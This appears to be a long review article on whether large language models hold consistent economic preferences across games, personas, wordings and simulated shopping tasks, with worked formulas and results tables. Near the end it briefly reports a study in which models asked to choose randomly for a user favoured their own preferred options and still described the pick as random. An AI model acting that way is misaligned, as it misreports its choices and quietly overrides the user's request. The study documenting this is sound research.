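Two members of the 2023 team returned to the budget task with newer models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025). The study tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the tasks about risk and about money for another person. Replacing the free answer with 21 listed options made no significant difference to the consistency of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which stayed above 0.99. The small models became less consistent, as GPT-3.5 had. On the risk task, Llama's index fell from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen's from 0.980 to 0.902.

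The small models also did worse when they had to answer all 25 rounds in a single reply. Qwen's index on the risk task dropped to 0.739 and Llama's on the other task dropped to 0.756, while the two larger models again stayed at 0.999 or above. A shopping agent that runs on a small model may have similar trouble when it fills a whole basket in one step.

Wang and colleagues then gave the four models the dictator, ultimatum and public goods games, along with a risk task in which the player opens boxes that may contain a bomb. The listed options changed the average decision in 55% of the comparisons and affected all four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 can therefore be almost perfectly consistent within each format of the budget task and still behave differently in a game when the format changes. The efficiency index can't detect this shift because it compares only choices a model made under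 the same wording.

Assigning the model a role, or persona, in the prompt, such as "act as a mathematician", had similar effects. Across 14 personas, none of the 112 comparisons in the budget tasks showed a significant change in consistency, but 35.7% of comparisons in the games showed a significant change in the decision itself. Occupations had more influence than age, gender, education or ethnicity. However, Andrews cites 2025 work by Wen in which expert roles, such as biotechnology expert or economist, made budget choices substantially less consistent.

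The wealth of the persona a model is given can also greatly affect its choices. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played simulated gambling games as a rich or a poor person, and its risk scores under different personas differed by as much as 4.15 standard deviations. The model may have learned how money affects people's attitudes to risk or may simply have acted out a stereotype, and the experiment could not distinguish the two.

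A model's choices can reasonably differ between personas. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the theory of revealed preference assumes a single agent makes all the choices. A model playing two roles is arguably not a single agent, so Andrews recommends testing consistency within one fixed role. A shopping agent should also buy different things for different users, but it should not assume, without asking, that a user with little money wants the cheapest blender.

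### Does a rule learned from some descriptions hold for others?

The tests so far changed one feature at a time. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) measured portability by changing the whole story around a game while keeping the actions and payoffs the same.

The researchers used the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, the beauty contest, lottery choices, and games in which two players each choose between two actions. For each game, they prepared 40 descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT. In one description of the dictator game, the model has received a surprise bonus at work and can give part of it to an anonymous recipient. In another, the money is left over from a research project. The amounts in each description vary at random. The main experiment used four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 12B and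 GPT-4.1-nano.

In the dictator game, for example, the researchers might hold back the description about leftover funds. They fit a straight line to the model's choices under a set of other descriptions to predict the gift from the size of the sum. They fit a second line to 70% of the choices about the leftover funds, then use both lines to predict the remaining 30%. The second line is a baseline, because no simple rule predicts a model perfectly. If the first line does as badly as the second, the model is hard to predict but the description has not changed its behaviour.

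The researchers compare the two rules by total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Each test case pairs a rule's prediction with the model's choice. Here is an invented example with 100 cases, simplified so that every gift is either high or low.

| Prediction, then actual gift | Imported rule | Local rule |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 40 | 45 |
| High, low | 30 | 5 |
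| Low, high | 10 | 5 |
| Low, low | 20 | 45 |

The distance is half the sum of the differences between the two columns, as shares of all cases:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(pair) − *Q*(pair)| = ½ (0.05 + 0.25 + 0.05 + 0.25) = 0.30.

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no pair in common.

The distance also limits how much the average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ between the two rules, as long as the score depends only on the prediction and the actual choice. Each average weights the four pairs by how often they occur, so only pairs whose frequency differs between the rules contribute to the gap. The gap is largest when the score is 1 for every pair that is more common under the local rule and 0 for the rest. The local rule then scores 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.30 higher, which equals the distance. In this example that score is accuracy, which is 90% for the local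 rule and 60% for the imported one. Other scores change less. For example, the share of cases in which the rule predicts a high gift differs by only 0.20.

In the experiment itself, the average distance was 0.349. This means a score between 0 and 1 could differ by up to 0.349 on average, depending on whether the rule came from the description being tested or from other descriptions. Gemma 3 12B had the largest average, 0.437, and the other three models were between 0.308 and 0.328. Llama's 70B version did no better than its 8B version, despite being almost nine times the size.

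| Task | Average distance | Change when the model reasons in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Beauty contest | about 0.20 | −0.010 |
| Games with two actions each | about 0.20 | −0.265 |
| Public goods game | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.480 | +0.093 |
| Dictator game | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust game | 0.525 | −0.044 |

The way a game was described affected models' choices most in the dictator and trust games, which involve generosity and trust, and barely affected them in lotteries. Dong and colleagues suggest that stories lead the model to take fairness or cooperation into account, whereas a lottery leaves little to interpret beyond the odds and the prizes.

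### How large is the effect?

The distance of 0.349 is the worst case, and the effect is much smaller on ordinary measures of prediction. The imported rule's typical error was about 3% larger than the local rule's when models answered directly, and about 1% larger when they reasoned first. In a separate analysis, adding the description the model had read as an input to a rule raised the share of variation the rule explained by 7.6 percentage points for direct answers and 3.4 points with reasoning.

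These results are compatible because the researchers compute the distance by sorting the predictions into up to 20 bins. Two predictions in different bins count as different, even when they are only a few dollars apart. A model that ignored the description would still score somewhat above zero, since each line is fitted to a different sample of choices.

The calculation may also exaggerate the contrast between lotteries and the dictator game. A lottery choice has only two possible answers, so many test cases share the same one, and cases that move between bins in opposite directions can cancel out. In the dictator game, the sum can be as high as $2,000 and the model can give any whole number of dollars. Few cases may share the same gift, so almost every change of bin adds to the distance. Prediction error doesn't have this problem, and lotteries are still the most consistent by that measure,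 with a gap of about 0.3%. But the games with two actions, at 2.6%, are close to the trust game, at 2.9%. Lottery choices therefore look stable on either measure, while the order of the other tasks depends on which one is used.

A straight line is a crude summary of behaviour, so Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis with more flexible rules. The average distance rose to between 0.372 and 0.611, which suggests that the straight line did not create the effect. Some of the increase may be noise, because flexible rules also fit chance patterns in each sample more closely. But a straight line might also miss part of a change, for example if a story made a model more generous with small sums and less generous with large ones.

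The choice of models is a more serious limitation for anyone interested in current shopping agents, because three of the four are small and all date from 2024 or 2025. GPT-4o was consistent in the budget task, which suggests that larger models may be less affected by some changes of format, but its decisions in the games still changed.

Dong and colleagues treat a detail in a game's description as irrelevant if it leaves the actions and dollar payoffs unchanged. They show that if a user cares only about payoffs and has a single best course of action, an agent that serves this user perfectly must behave the same way under every description. But some descriptions may change what a decent person would do. One version of the ultimatum game divides the advance for a co-authored book, and a co-author has a claim to that money that a collaborator on another project might not have. In the trust game,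 the money may sit in the account of a company that the model owns with a partner. People respond to such details too, as the Orma did when a public goods game reminded them of village collections. If a description changes the social norm, a different answer may be reasonable, and the distance then measures sensitivity to norms as well as instability.

This objection applies much less to changes in the order of two portfolios or in how a prompt states a price. There is no norm of putting more money in the first portfolio on a list, so the order effects that Buchanan and Foster found are easier to call errors.

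### Does reasoning make models steadier?

Reasoning before answering might help a model ignore the story and work out the payoffs. In the portability experiment, it lowered the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. Most of the improvement came from the two-action games, where the prompt lists the payoffs for every combination of actions. In the ultimatum game, reasoning made behaviour less portable, and the distance for Llama 3.1 70B rose by about half. One possible reason is that reasoning about fairness leaves more room for the story to affect the answer than reasoning about expected value does. In the ultimatum game, 88.8% of the explanations used the language of fairness, while 99.5% of those for lottery choices mentioned expected value.

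Dong and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that its developer trained to reason, which is different from asking a model to explain itself. Its distances were 0.049 in lotteries, 0.129 in the beauty contest and 0.049 in the games with two actions, close to the best of the other models each time. They did not test it in the four social games, where the other models were least portable, so we can't tell from its results whether training a model to reason would make it portable there.

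When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their choice before making it, an option's position in the list had a larger effect in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds of choosing the first of two equally good portfolios rose from about 1.2:1 to about 14:1. In Qwen 3 8B, the bias switched from the first option to the second. However, Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that reasoned longer broke fewer axioms of rational choice. Longer reasoning may remove contradictions but not the influence of layout, and a shopping agent needs to be free of both.

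### From one prompt to a shop

Repeating a single prompt many times measures a model's choices precisely only for that wording. Suppose a model's share of B choices varies across wordings of the blender question with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. An evaluator who runs one wording a thousand times will know that wording's share almost exactly, but the share under a second wording will still typically differ from it by about 21 points (15 × √2), because each wording has its own deviation from the average. Averaging over 40 wordings reduces the typical error in predicting a new one to about 15 points, and adding more wordings barely reduces it further.

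Moving a choice from a game to a shop page changes at least the wording. The agent must also search, read and decide when to stop, so the error in predicting its shopping choices from its game choices is likely to be larger than the variation between text prompts. That variation is still worth measuring because it is easy to measure and gives a rough minimum for the error. Evaluators learn more if they reverse the order of the products, state prices in more than one way and add an inferior third option, as well as changing the user's name.

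The lottery results give some reason to expect less variation with blenders than with gifts, since choosing a blender depends mostly on stated numbers. But a product page also contains brand names, photographs and sales copy, which give a model far more to interpret than two prices and two ratings.

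## Do preferences measured in simple tasks predict choices in harder ones?

Rewording a game doesn't change its structure. A shopping agent also has to decide whether to buy the blender on the screen or open another page, and it may have to weigh conflicting goals. Researchers have built these demands into tasks that are harder than a short game but don't involve shopping: a job search, dilemmas that last several rounds, a drone flight, and hospital triage. A preference that fails to predict choices in these tasks is unlikely to predict purchases.

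### Sharing money and holding out for a better wage

In the US Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave the same models an easy task and a harder one. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

The easy task was a dictator game in which the recipient could refuse the offer, but the dictator would then keep the whole pot. A selfish dictator would therefore offer nothing, as Gemma 3 did. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 offered about half. The size of the pot barely affected the share any model offered.

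Cook and colleagues fitted the offers to a standard formula for people who dislike inequality. If the dictator gives away a share *p* of the pot, the result is worth

*v*(*p*) = (1 − *p*) − *α* max(1 − 2*p*, 0) − *β* max(2*p* − 1, 0),

where *α* measures the dislike of having more than the other player and *β* the dislike of having less. Keeping everything is worth 1 − *α* and an even split is worth 0.5, so the dictator should split evenly whenever *α* is above 0.5. Converted from logarithms, the estimates of *α* ran from about 1.5 to 3.7 for most models. The exceptions were Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.17, and Gemma 3, whose offers never varied enough to give an estimate. The human average that Cook and colleagues cite is about 0.42.

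The direction of this difference is more certain than its size. The offers depend only on how sharply an offer's value to the model falls on each side of an even split, relative to the random noise in the answers. Those two slopes aren't enough to determine *α*, *β* and the noise separately. For example, an *α* of 2 and a *β* of 1.5 predict the same offers as an *α* of 1.25 and a *β* of 0.5 with half the noise. But every combination that produces a cluster of offers around half has an *α* above 0.5, so these models do look more averse to inequality than the average person.

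The models' explanations suggest that some of them treated the task as an ultimatum game, in which the proposer gets nothing if the offer is refused. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that people commonly accept such offers. Gemma 3's explanation for its tiny offer was "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". In this task, either model would have kept all the money if its offer had been refused.

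The model's role also affected its generosity. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44% of the pot when it played the dictator in a scenario told in the third person, and about 1% when it advised the dictator. Llama 4 Scout showed almost the same gap. A shopping agent is closer to the adviser because it spends someone else's money, so a generosity score measured when the model plays the dictator may not apply to it.

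Cook and colleagues also hid the social context by recasting the game as a currency trade. A trader with a position worth $100,000 can offer a buyer a discount. If the buyer accepts, the trader loses the discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader receives the full value. The payoffs match the dictator game, but offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. Cook and colleagues attribute this partly to the models no longer recognising a famous game. The new story also removes the norm of sharing, since nobody expects a trader to split a position with a bank. Online shopping also has no second player who expects a fair share, so the currency trade probably predicts shopping choices better than the original game does.

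In the harder task, the model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one wage offer each day. If the worker accepts, they earn that wage every day for the rest of their life. If they refuse, they wait for the next day's offer, with a stated chance of dying before it comes. A shopper who can buy the current product or keep looking faces a similar choice.

The wages that a model accepts and refuses imply a discount factor, *δ*, which is what a dollar tomorrow is worth today. The researchers show the model a range of wages and look for its cutoff, *w*, where it switches from refusing to accepting. At the cutoff, both actions should be worth the same. Accepting is worth *w*/(1 − *δ*), the value of that wage every day from now on. Refusing is worth today's benefit, *b*, plus *δ* times the expected value of tomorrow's choice. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

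*δ* = (*w* − *b*) / (*w* − *b* + *G*),

where *G* is the average amount by which tomorrow's offer will beat the cutoff, counting worse offers as zero.

Suppose the benefit is $100 and every wage between $100 and $200 is equally likely. A model that accepts $120 or more has a *G* of $32 and a discount factor of 20/52, or 0.38. A model that accepts only $180 or more has a *G* of $2 and a discount factor of 80/82, or 0.98. A cutoff below $100 makes no sense at any discount factor, because the model would give up a larger benefit for a smaller wage.

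Many of the models' answers failed this test. Some models had no clear cutoff between the wages they accepted and the wages they refused, and others had a cutoff that no discount factor could explain.

| Model | Experiments with a clear cutoff | Of these, consistent with some discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 1,080 | 874 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 1,030 | 736 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | 1,029 | 700 |
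| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus (14B) | 618 | 273 |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | 226 | 186 |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 134 | almost none |

Larger models did better, but the version of Phi 4 with extra reasoning training did worse than the ordinary one. Mistral v0.3 accepted almost any wage.

Where a discount factor existed, the averages were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8 a day, $100 in ten days would be worth only about $11 now. The estimates also depended on how the task was described. When Cook and colleagues described it as selling a financial asset, Phi 4's discount factor was about 0.58 and Mistral Small 3.1's was about 0.18. When they described it as a job search, the figures were about 0.20 and 0.64, which made Mistral Small 3.1 the more patient model.

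These numbers probably do not measure patience. Under the job-search prompt, the model's goal is to maximise its lifetime income, so a dollar next week should count as much as a dollar today, apart from the chance of dying. The task therefore has a correct cutoff, and a low discount factor may reflect poor calculation rather than impatience. All eight models raised their cutoff when the average wage was higher, but seven did not measurably adjust it to the chance of dying, which suggests that they were using a rule of thumb rather than planning ahead.

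Cook and colleagues conclude that preferences become less coherent as tasks become more complex, but their test of the dictator game was less strict than their test of the job search. They acknowledge that the inequality formula can fit almost any set of dictator-game offers, whereas the job-search model rules out many patterns of answers. They call the dictator choices consistent mainly because the size of the pot didn't matter, yet changing the role or the story moved some offers from half the pot to nothing. The models did struggle with the harder job-search problem, but their dictator choices give little reason to think that they had stable preferences even in the simpler game.

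### From choice lists to social dilemmas

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, compares simple and harder tasks on a single scale. It gave three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) 15 sets of simple choices, most of them established in research on people, and then had them play three dilemmas. In some of the simple choices, the model divided tokens between itself and another person, and in others it weighed tokens for itself against money for an environmental cause.

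Each dilemma lasted one to five rounds. The model played against a program whose rule was in the prompt. In each round, the model received ten tokens and picked a number from 0 to 10.

- The public goods game is a two-player version of the one described earlier.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players pay into a fund, and if the fund falls short of a threshold, a loss may destroy some or all of what they kept.
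- In the common-pool dilemma, both players draw on a shared stock, which pays less per unit of effort as they draw harder and can collapse.

The choices also changed an environmental score, which never counted towards anyone's earnings. The researchers assumed that a model values the outcome of a game at

*U* = *θ*ₘ[(1 − *θ*ₐ)*X* + *θ*ₐ*Y*] − *θ*ₑ|*X* − *Y*| + *θ*ᵥ*E*,

up to a fixed scale. *X* is the model's money, *Y* is its partner's and *E* is the environmental score. The weights *θ*ₘ, *θ*ₑ and *θ*ᵥ show how much money, equality and the environment matter, and their sizes add up to 1. The altruism weight, *θ*ₐ, is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner.

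A model can hold such values and still act against them, so the researchers estimated five kinds of error or habit at the same time. A model may discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, choose loosely between options of similar value, repeat its last action, or pick at random. The probability of an action *a* is

*P*(*a*) = (1 − *ε*)[(1 − *ω*)*P*_full(*a*) + *ω* *P*_one(*a*)] + *ε*/11,

where *P*_full comes from planning to the end of the game, *P*_one from looking one round ahead, *ω* is how often the model does the latter, and *ε* is how often it picks one of the 11 actions at random. A small contribution might then count as selfishness or as short-sightedness, depending on which fits the model's other choices better. The two explanations can still be hard to separate when they fit about equally well.

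With no instructions about what to value, all three models looked far more generous in the simple choices than in the dilemmas. Their altruism weight was about 0.5 in the simple choices, meaning they valued a token for the other person as much as one for themselves, but close to zero in every dilemma. Their environmental weight also fell, almost to zero for all three models in the common-pool dilemma.

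This difference is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose, leaving the environment aside, that each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 tokens to the model and 0.7 to its partner. With an altruism weight of 0.5, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 and keeping it is worth 0.5, so the model should contribute all ten of its tokens. With a weight of zero, contributing a token is worth 0.6 and keeping it is worth 1, so the model should contribute nothing.

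The researchers then used each model's choices in the simple tasks to predict what it would do in the last round of a game. In all nine combinations of model and dilemma, the model earned more for itself than predicted. Poor planning can't explain this gap, because the last round leaves nothing to plan.

Predictions from one dilemma to another worked better. The researchers estimated values and error rates in one game and used them, unadjusted, to predict choices in the others. For this test, they gave the models personas with stated priorities. They compared the predictions with a benchmark that assumed the models always followed those priorities perfectly. Across three models and six pairings of games, the transferred estimates predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the benchmark in 15 of 18 cases. For every model, estimates from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted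 choices in the other two games.

This benchmark is easy to beat because it never makes mistakes and so predicts an error-prone model badly. The dilemmas also resemble one another more than they resemble the simple choices. They all use the same ten tokens, the same range of actions, and a partner who also moves. This shared format may account for part of the carry-over. The researchers used only one description of each game, so they could not check how much the estimates depend on wording. Similarly, making a dictator game played by people more like a request for donations improved predictions only of donations. Shopping tasks differ in format from both the simple choices and the dilemmas.

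### Do instructions carry over?

A user who states what they want gives the agent less room to fall back on its own tendencies. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* uses personas to test how well such statements guide a model's choices across tasks. The researchers wrote 24 personas, each a short paragraph in plain language about how much the model should care about its own money, other people's money, equality and the environment. One told the model to care about none of these, so only the other 23 gave priorities that could be compared with its choices.

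The models broadly followed the instructions in every setting. The correlation between the intended and estimated weights was 0.83 in the simple choices and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the dilemmas. Personas that cared only about other people's money had an average altruism weight of 0.93 in the dilemmas, compared with 0.05 for those that cared only about their own.

Smaller differences between personas mostly disappeared. In the dilemmas, personas meant to put a third of their weight on money put 0.47 on it, and those meant to put half on it put 0.48. The same instruction could also have very different effects in different games. A persona that cared only about the environment had an environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool one. If shopping works similarly, an agent will probably act on "quality is all that matters", but may treat "quality matters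 a little more than price" much like "they matter equally".

Telling a model who the user is affected its choices less than telling it what the user wants. Cook and colleagues gave models descriptions of 60 fictional American users, with details such as age, job, education and home town. These personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's dictator offers, but only about 1% of the variation in its job-search decisions. For the other models, they explained at most about 6% in either task.

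Cook and colleagues also tried to change the models' choices by altering their internal activity. They ran pairs of prompts that differed in a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and recorded the difference in that activity. Adding or subtracting this difference, called a control vector, while the model answers can push it towards selfishness or fairness. A vector built from the currency trade also shifted offers in the ordinary dictator game. In the job search, vectors for patience and risk tolerance had inconsistent effects. One for risk moved Phi 4's discount factor over a wide range but barely changed Gemma 3's. If Gemma 3 sets its cutoff by a rule of thumb, there may be no single preference for the vector to change.

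### When the ranking survives

Some models may be consistently more cautious than others, even if none is equally cautious everywhere. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and 100 people on three simulated tasks: steering a drone past obstacles in a hidden wind, judging how urgently a patient needed care, and dividing money between safer and riskier assets.

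In each task, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100, and Sun and colleagues sorted its decision into one of five categories, from most cautious to boldest. Recording both distinguishes a model that chooses boldly despite rating the danger high from one that does so after rating it low. They then fitted a curve showing the expected decision at each danger rating, and used the curve's average height to measure the model's risk attitude.

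Five models ranked in the same order in all three tasks: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the rankings (Kendall's *W* = 1.00) after leaving out Grok 4. Including it lowers *W* to about 0.62, which is not statistically significant with only six models.

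Dropping a model after seeing the results makes agreement easier to find, but the agreement among the remaining five is probably real. Five models can be ranked in 120 different orders, so the chance that two further tasks would both repeat the first task's order by luck is 1 in 14,400. Even if the researchers could have dropped any one of the six, luck would have produced a perfect match at most about once in 2,400 attempts. Six models are too few to show how common exceptions like Grok 4 are.

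Erratic behaviour within a task only partly predicted whether a model would keep its place in the ranking. When Grok 4 perceived similar levels of danger, it made its most common triage decision 66% of the time, the lowest figure of any model in any task. But Qwen3-Max's danger ratings varied much more than Grok 4's across repeated drone flights under identical conditions, and it kept its place.

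Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each model's decisions responded to an increase in perceived danger, and the models ranked differently from task to task. A seller who knew which model was more cautious would therefore still know little about how sharply that model's purchases fall when a price rises.

The shift between simple choices and dilemmas was large, but all three models in the dilemma study became more selfish, so their ranking could still be stable. The study also gives some direct evidence that the ranking of personas carries over. With Gemma and Qwen, the personas that looked most altruistic in the simple choices also tended to look most altruistic in the dilemmas. The match was weaker for the weights on money and the environment.

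The reversal between Phi 4 and Mistral Small 3.1 in the job search is harder to reconcile with stable rankings. Both models are much smaller than the ones Sun and colleagues tested, and their discount factors varied widely even under one description, so poor measurement may explain part of the reversal. Sun and colleagues also compared three extended tasks with one another, rather than a short question with an extended task. Their result supports using one realistic test to choose a model for another realistic task, but gives weaker support for using a two-line question to do so.

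### Preferring an outcome and working for it

A model's preferences can predict its choices without making it try harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another, or adopting one of two policies. They used the answers to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The estimates predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to make them, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

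Zhou and Ackerman then offered the outcomes as prizes. They asked the models to write an essay, summarize a grant proposal, report on a technical failure or translate from Chinese, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Each comparison paired a piece written for a prize the model valued highly with one written for a prize it valued little. Three other language models judged the two pieces without seeing the prizes.

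| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Highly valued prize against a prize of little value | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

The highly valued prizes made no clear difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. A larger gap in value between the prizes made no clear difference either. The other comparisons show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell. The weaker work for harmful prizes also shows that the models did not ignore the prize. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful prizes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the weaker work may reflect that training.

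The 94.4% accuracy measures how well the estimates predict more choices of the kind used to make them, while the 51.2% win rate measures whether those estimates affect a different activity, so the two results are compatible. Slama and colleagues found a similar divide in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). According to Zhou and Ackerman, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did other tasks. Recommending a product is more like giving donation advice than like writing a better essay for a prize.

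Preferences may still affect effort when the task itself produces the preferred outcome. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. In the writing tasks, by contrast, the outcome was a prize that a sponsor might pay later.

Betley and colleagues also found that a model's preferences can influence choices that a user has asked it to make at random. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and, in separate conversations, asked them to pick randomly between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they said they preferred. They did so even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly, and most of their answers still presented the pick as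 random. If a shopper asks an agent to pick either of two similar blenders, the agent may likewise pick the one it prefers.

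## What do AI agents choose in simulated shops?

The first large simulated shop for language agents tested competence, not preferences. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled it with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and paid online workers to write 12,087 requests, each based on a target product. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. The agent searches, opens pages, picks options such as colour and size, and buys. It then receives a score from 0 to 1:

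*r* = *r*_type × (matching attributes + matching options + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1).

The factor *r*_type lowers the score if the agent buys the wrong kind of product, such as plant-based meat instead of butter.

Suppose a user asks for a red blender with a glass jar for under $70. If blenders A and B both meet these requirements, each scores 1, even if B costs $20 more. A green blender with a glass jar for under $70 scores 2/3. Star ratings don't affect the score. An agent that always bought the most expensive match would score as well as one that always bought the cheapest, so the score doesn't measure how an agent trades off price against quality.

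The best agent in 2022 met 29% of the requests in full, compared with 59% for human experts. A simple rule that searched for the full text of the request and bought the first result met 9.6%. A follow-up paper by Yang, Chen and Narasimhan, *Towards an Enhanced, Faithful, and Adaptable Web Interaction Environment*, listed the score's faithfulness to human judgement among the things to improve.

### How a shop becomes an experiment

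To study an agent's preferences, researchers need a shop where several products fit the request, and they need to know why the agent picked one of them. In an ordinary shop, an agent might choose a blender because of its rating, its brand or its place at the top of the page, and these often go together. Researchers can separate these effects by keeping the products fixed and randomly changing their prices, ratings, positions and labels from run to run.

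In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning, in a simulated shop called ACES. The shop shows eight products from Amazon in two rows of four. The agent sees a screenshot and picks a product that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 random versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines.

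They then described the attractiveness of product *j* on page *i* as

*Uᵢⱼ* = position + labels + *β*_price ln(priceᵢⱼ) + *β*_rating ratingᵢⱼ + *β*_reviews ln(reviewsᵢⱼ) + *θⱼ* + *εᵢⱼ*,

where *θⱼ* covers whatever stays the same about the product, such as its brand, and *εᵢⱼ* is random. Writing *V* for *U* without the random part, the probability that the agent picks product *j* is

*P*(*j*) = exp(*Vᵢⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*Vᵢₖ*).

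Buchanan and Foster used the same kind of formula for choices between portfolios.

For Claude Sonnet 4, *β*_price was −1.623. If a seller cuts blender B from $60 to $54, the logarithm of its price falls by 0.105, so *V* rises by 1.623 × 0.105 = 0.171. This multiplies the odds that the agent buys B by exp(0.171), or about 1.19. If the agent bought B in 50% of runs before the cut, it would buy B in about 54% afterwards.

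Rating had a much larger effect, with a coefficient of 4.913. B's extra half star adds 2.46 to *V*, while its higher price ($60 against $40) subtracts only 0.66. If the two blenders were the only products on the page and were otherwise alike, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick B about 86% of the time. GPT-4.1's coefficients give 97%.

These estimates rely on a formula that assumes other products on the page don't affect the odds between A and B. But for most of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested, adding a worse third portfolio changed the odds between the other two. The formula also assumes that the response to price is smooth, so it would not capture a model whose choices depend only on which product is cheaper. The coefficients are best treated as averages for pages like the ones in the experiment.

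### How agents respond to prices and ratings

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their software, ABxLab, fetches each page of a website, changes the price, rating or text in the page's code, and passes the result to the agent. Researchers can therefore experiment on an existing site without building one.

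In each trial, the agent starts with two product pages open in separate browser tabs and has to add "the best product" to the basket. It can switch tabs, scroll and click, with a limit of ten actions. It reads the text on the visible part of each page but sees no pictures. The main experiment used 50 pairs of products. Each pair came from one category, with ratings no more than 10 points apart out of 100 and prices no more than 50% apart. Cherep and colleagues then repeated the experiment with pairs that had equal ratings, and again after making the displayed prices equal too.

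The table gives the effect of each feature in percentage points. Since the agent picks one of two products, an effect of 60 points means it picks the product with that feature about 80% of the time, other things being equal. Figures in parentheses are not statistically significant.

| | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, ratings equal | Seen first | Nudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 16.7 | 13.4 |
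| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | (20.4) | (−9.2) | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | (−2.0) | 31.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | (5.2) | (1.4) |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | (2.9) | (−0.9) | (1.3) | 88.8 | (0.5) |
| People | (5.0) | (9.4) | not tested | (4.0) | 9.9 |

Fifteen of the 17 models significantly favoured the higher-rated product, and 13 favoured the cheaper one. Price usually mattered far more when ratings were equal, which suggests that many models compare ratings first and turn to price when ratings don't settle the choice. When the displayed prices were also made equal, the originally cheaper product lost its advantage, so the models had been responding to the price itself and not to something else that tends to go with a low price.

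The direction of a difference between products mattered more than its size. Cherep and colleagues tested a wider range of gaps and found that once a product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further had little additional effect. An agent that behaves this way might pay $20 more for an extra tenth of a star almost as readily as for an extra half star.

However, models can fail to choose the better product when the difference is very small. Allouah and colleagues showed agents eight products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. An agent choosing at random would fail to pick the better one 87.5% of the time. With a 1% discount, GPT-4o failed 25.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 0.5% of the time. When the difference was a tenth of a star in the rating, GPT-4o failed 71.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 28.7% of the time, while Gemini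 2.5 Flash never failed. Some of the agents that failed treated all the products as the same. Others detected the lower price but treated it as a display error.

The people in the ABxLab table were 30 online participants, who each made 50 of the same choices as the models. They responded less than most models to ratings, price and order, but more than nine of the 17 models to nudges. Averaged over the four features, the effect was about 7 percentage points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are strongly biased. But people have different tastes. A group in which one person wants a lighter product and another wants a familiar brand will show a weaker average response to price than one model with the same taste in every run. The lack of pictures may also have made the models rely more on numbers.

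In ACES, however, a 1% price rise reduced a product's sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%, depending on the model. Allouah and colleagues note that this is broadly similar to estimates for human shoppers choosing between brands. So the evidence that agents react too strongly to price is weaker than it appears from the ABxLab table.

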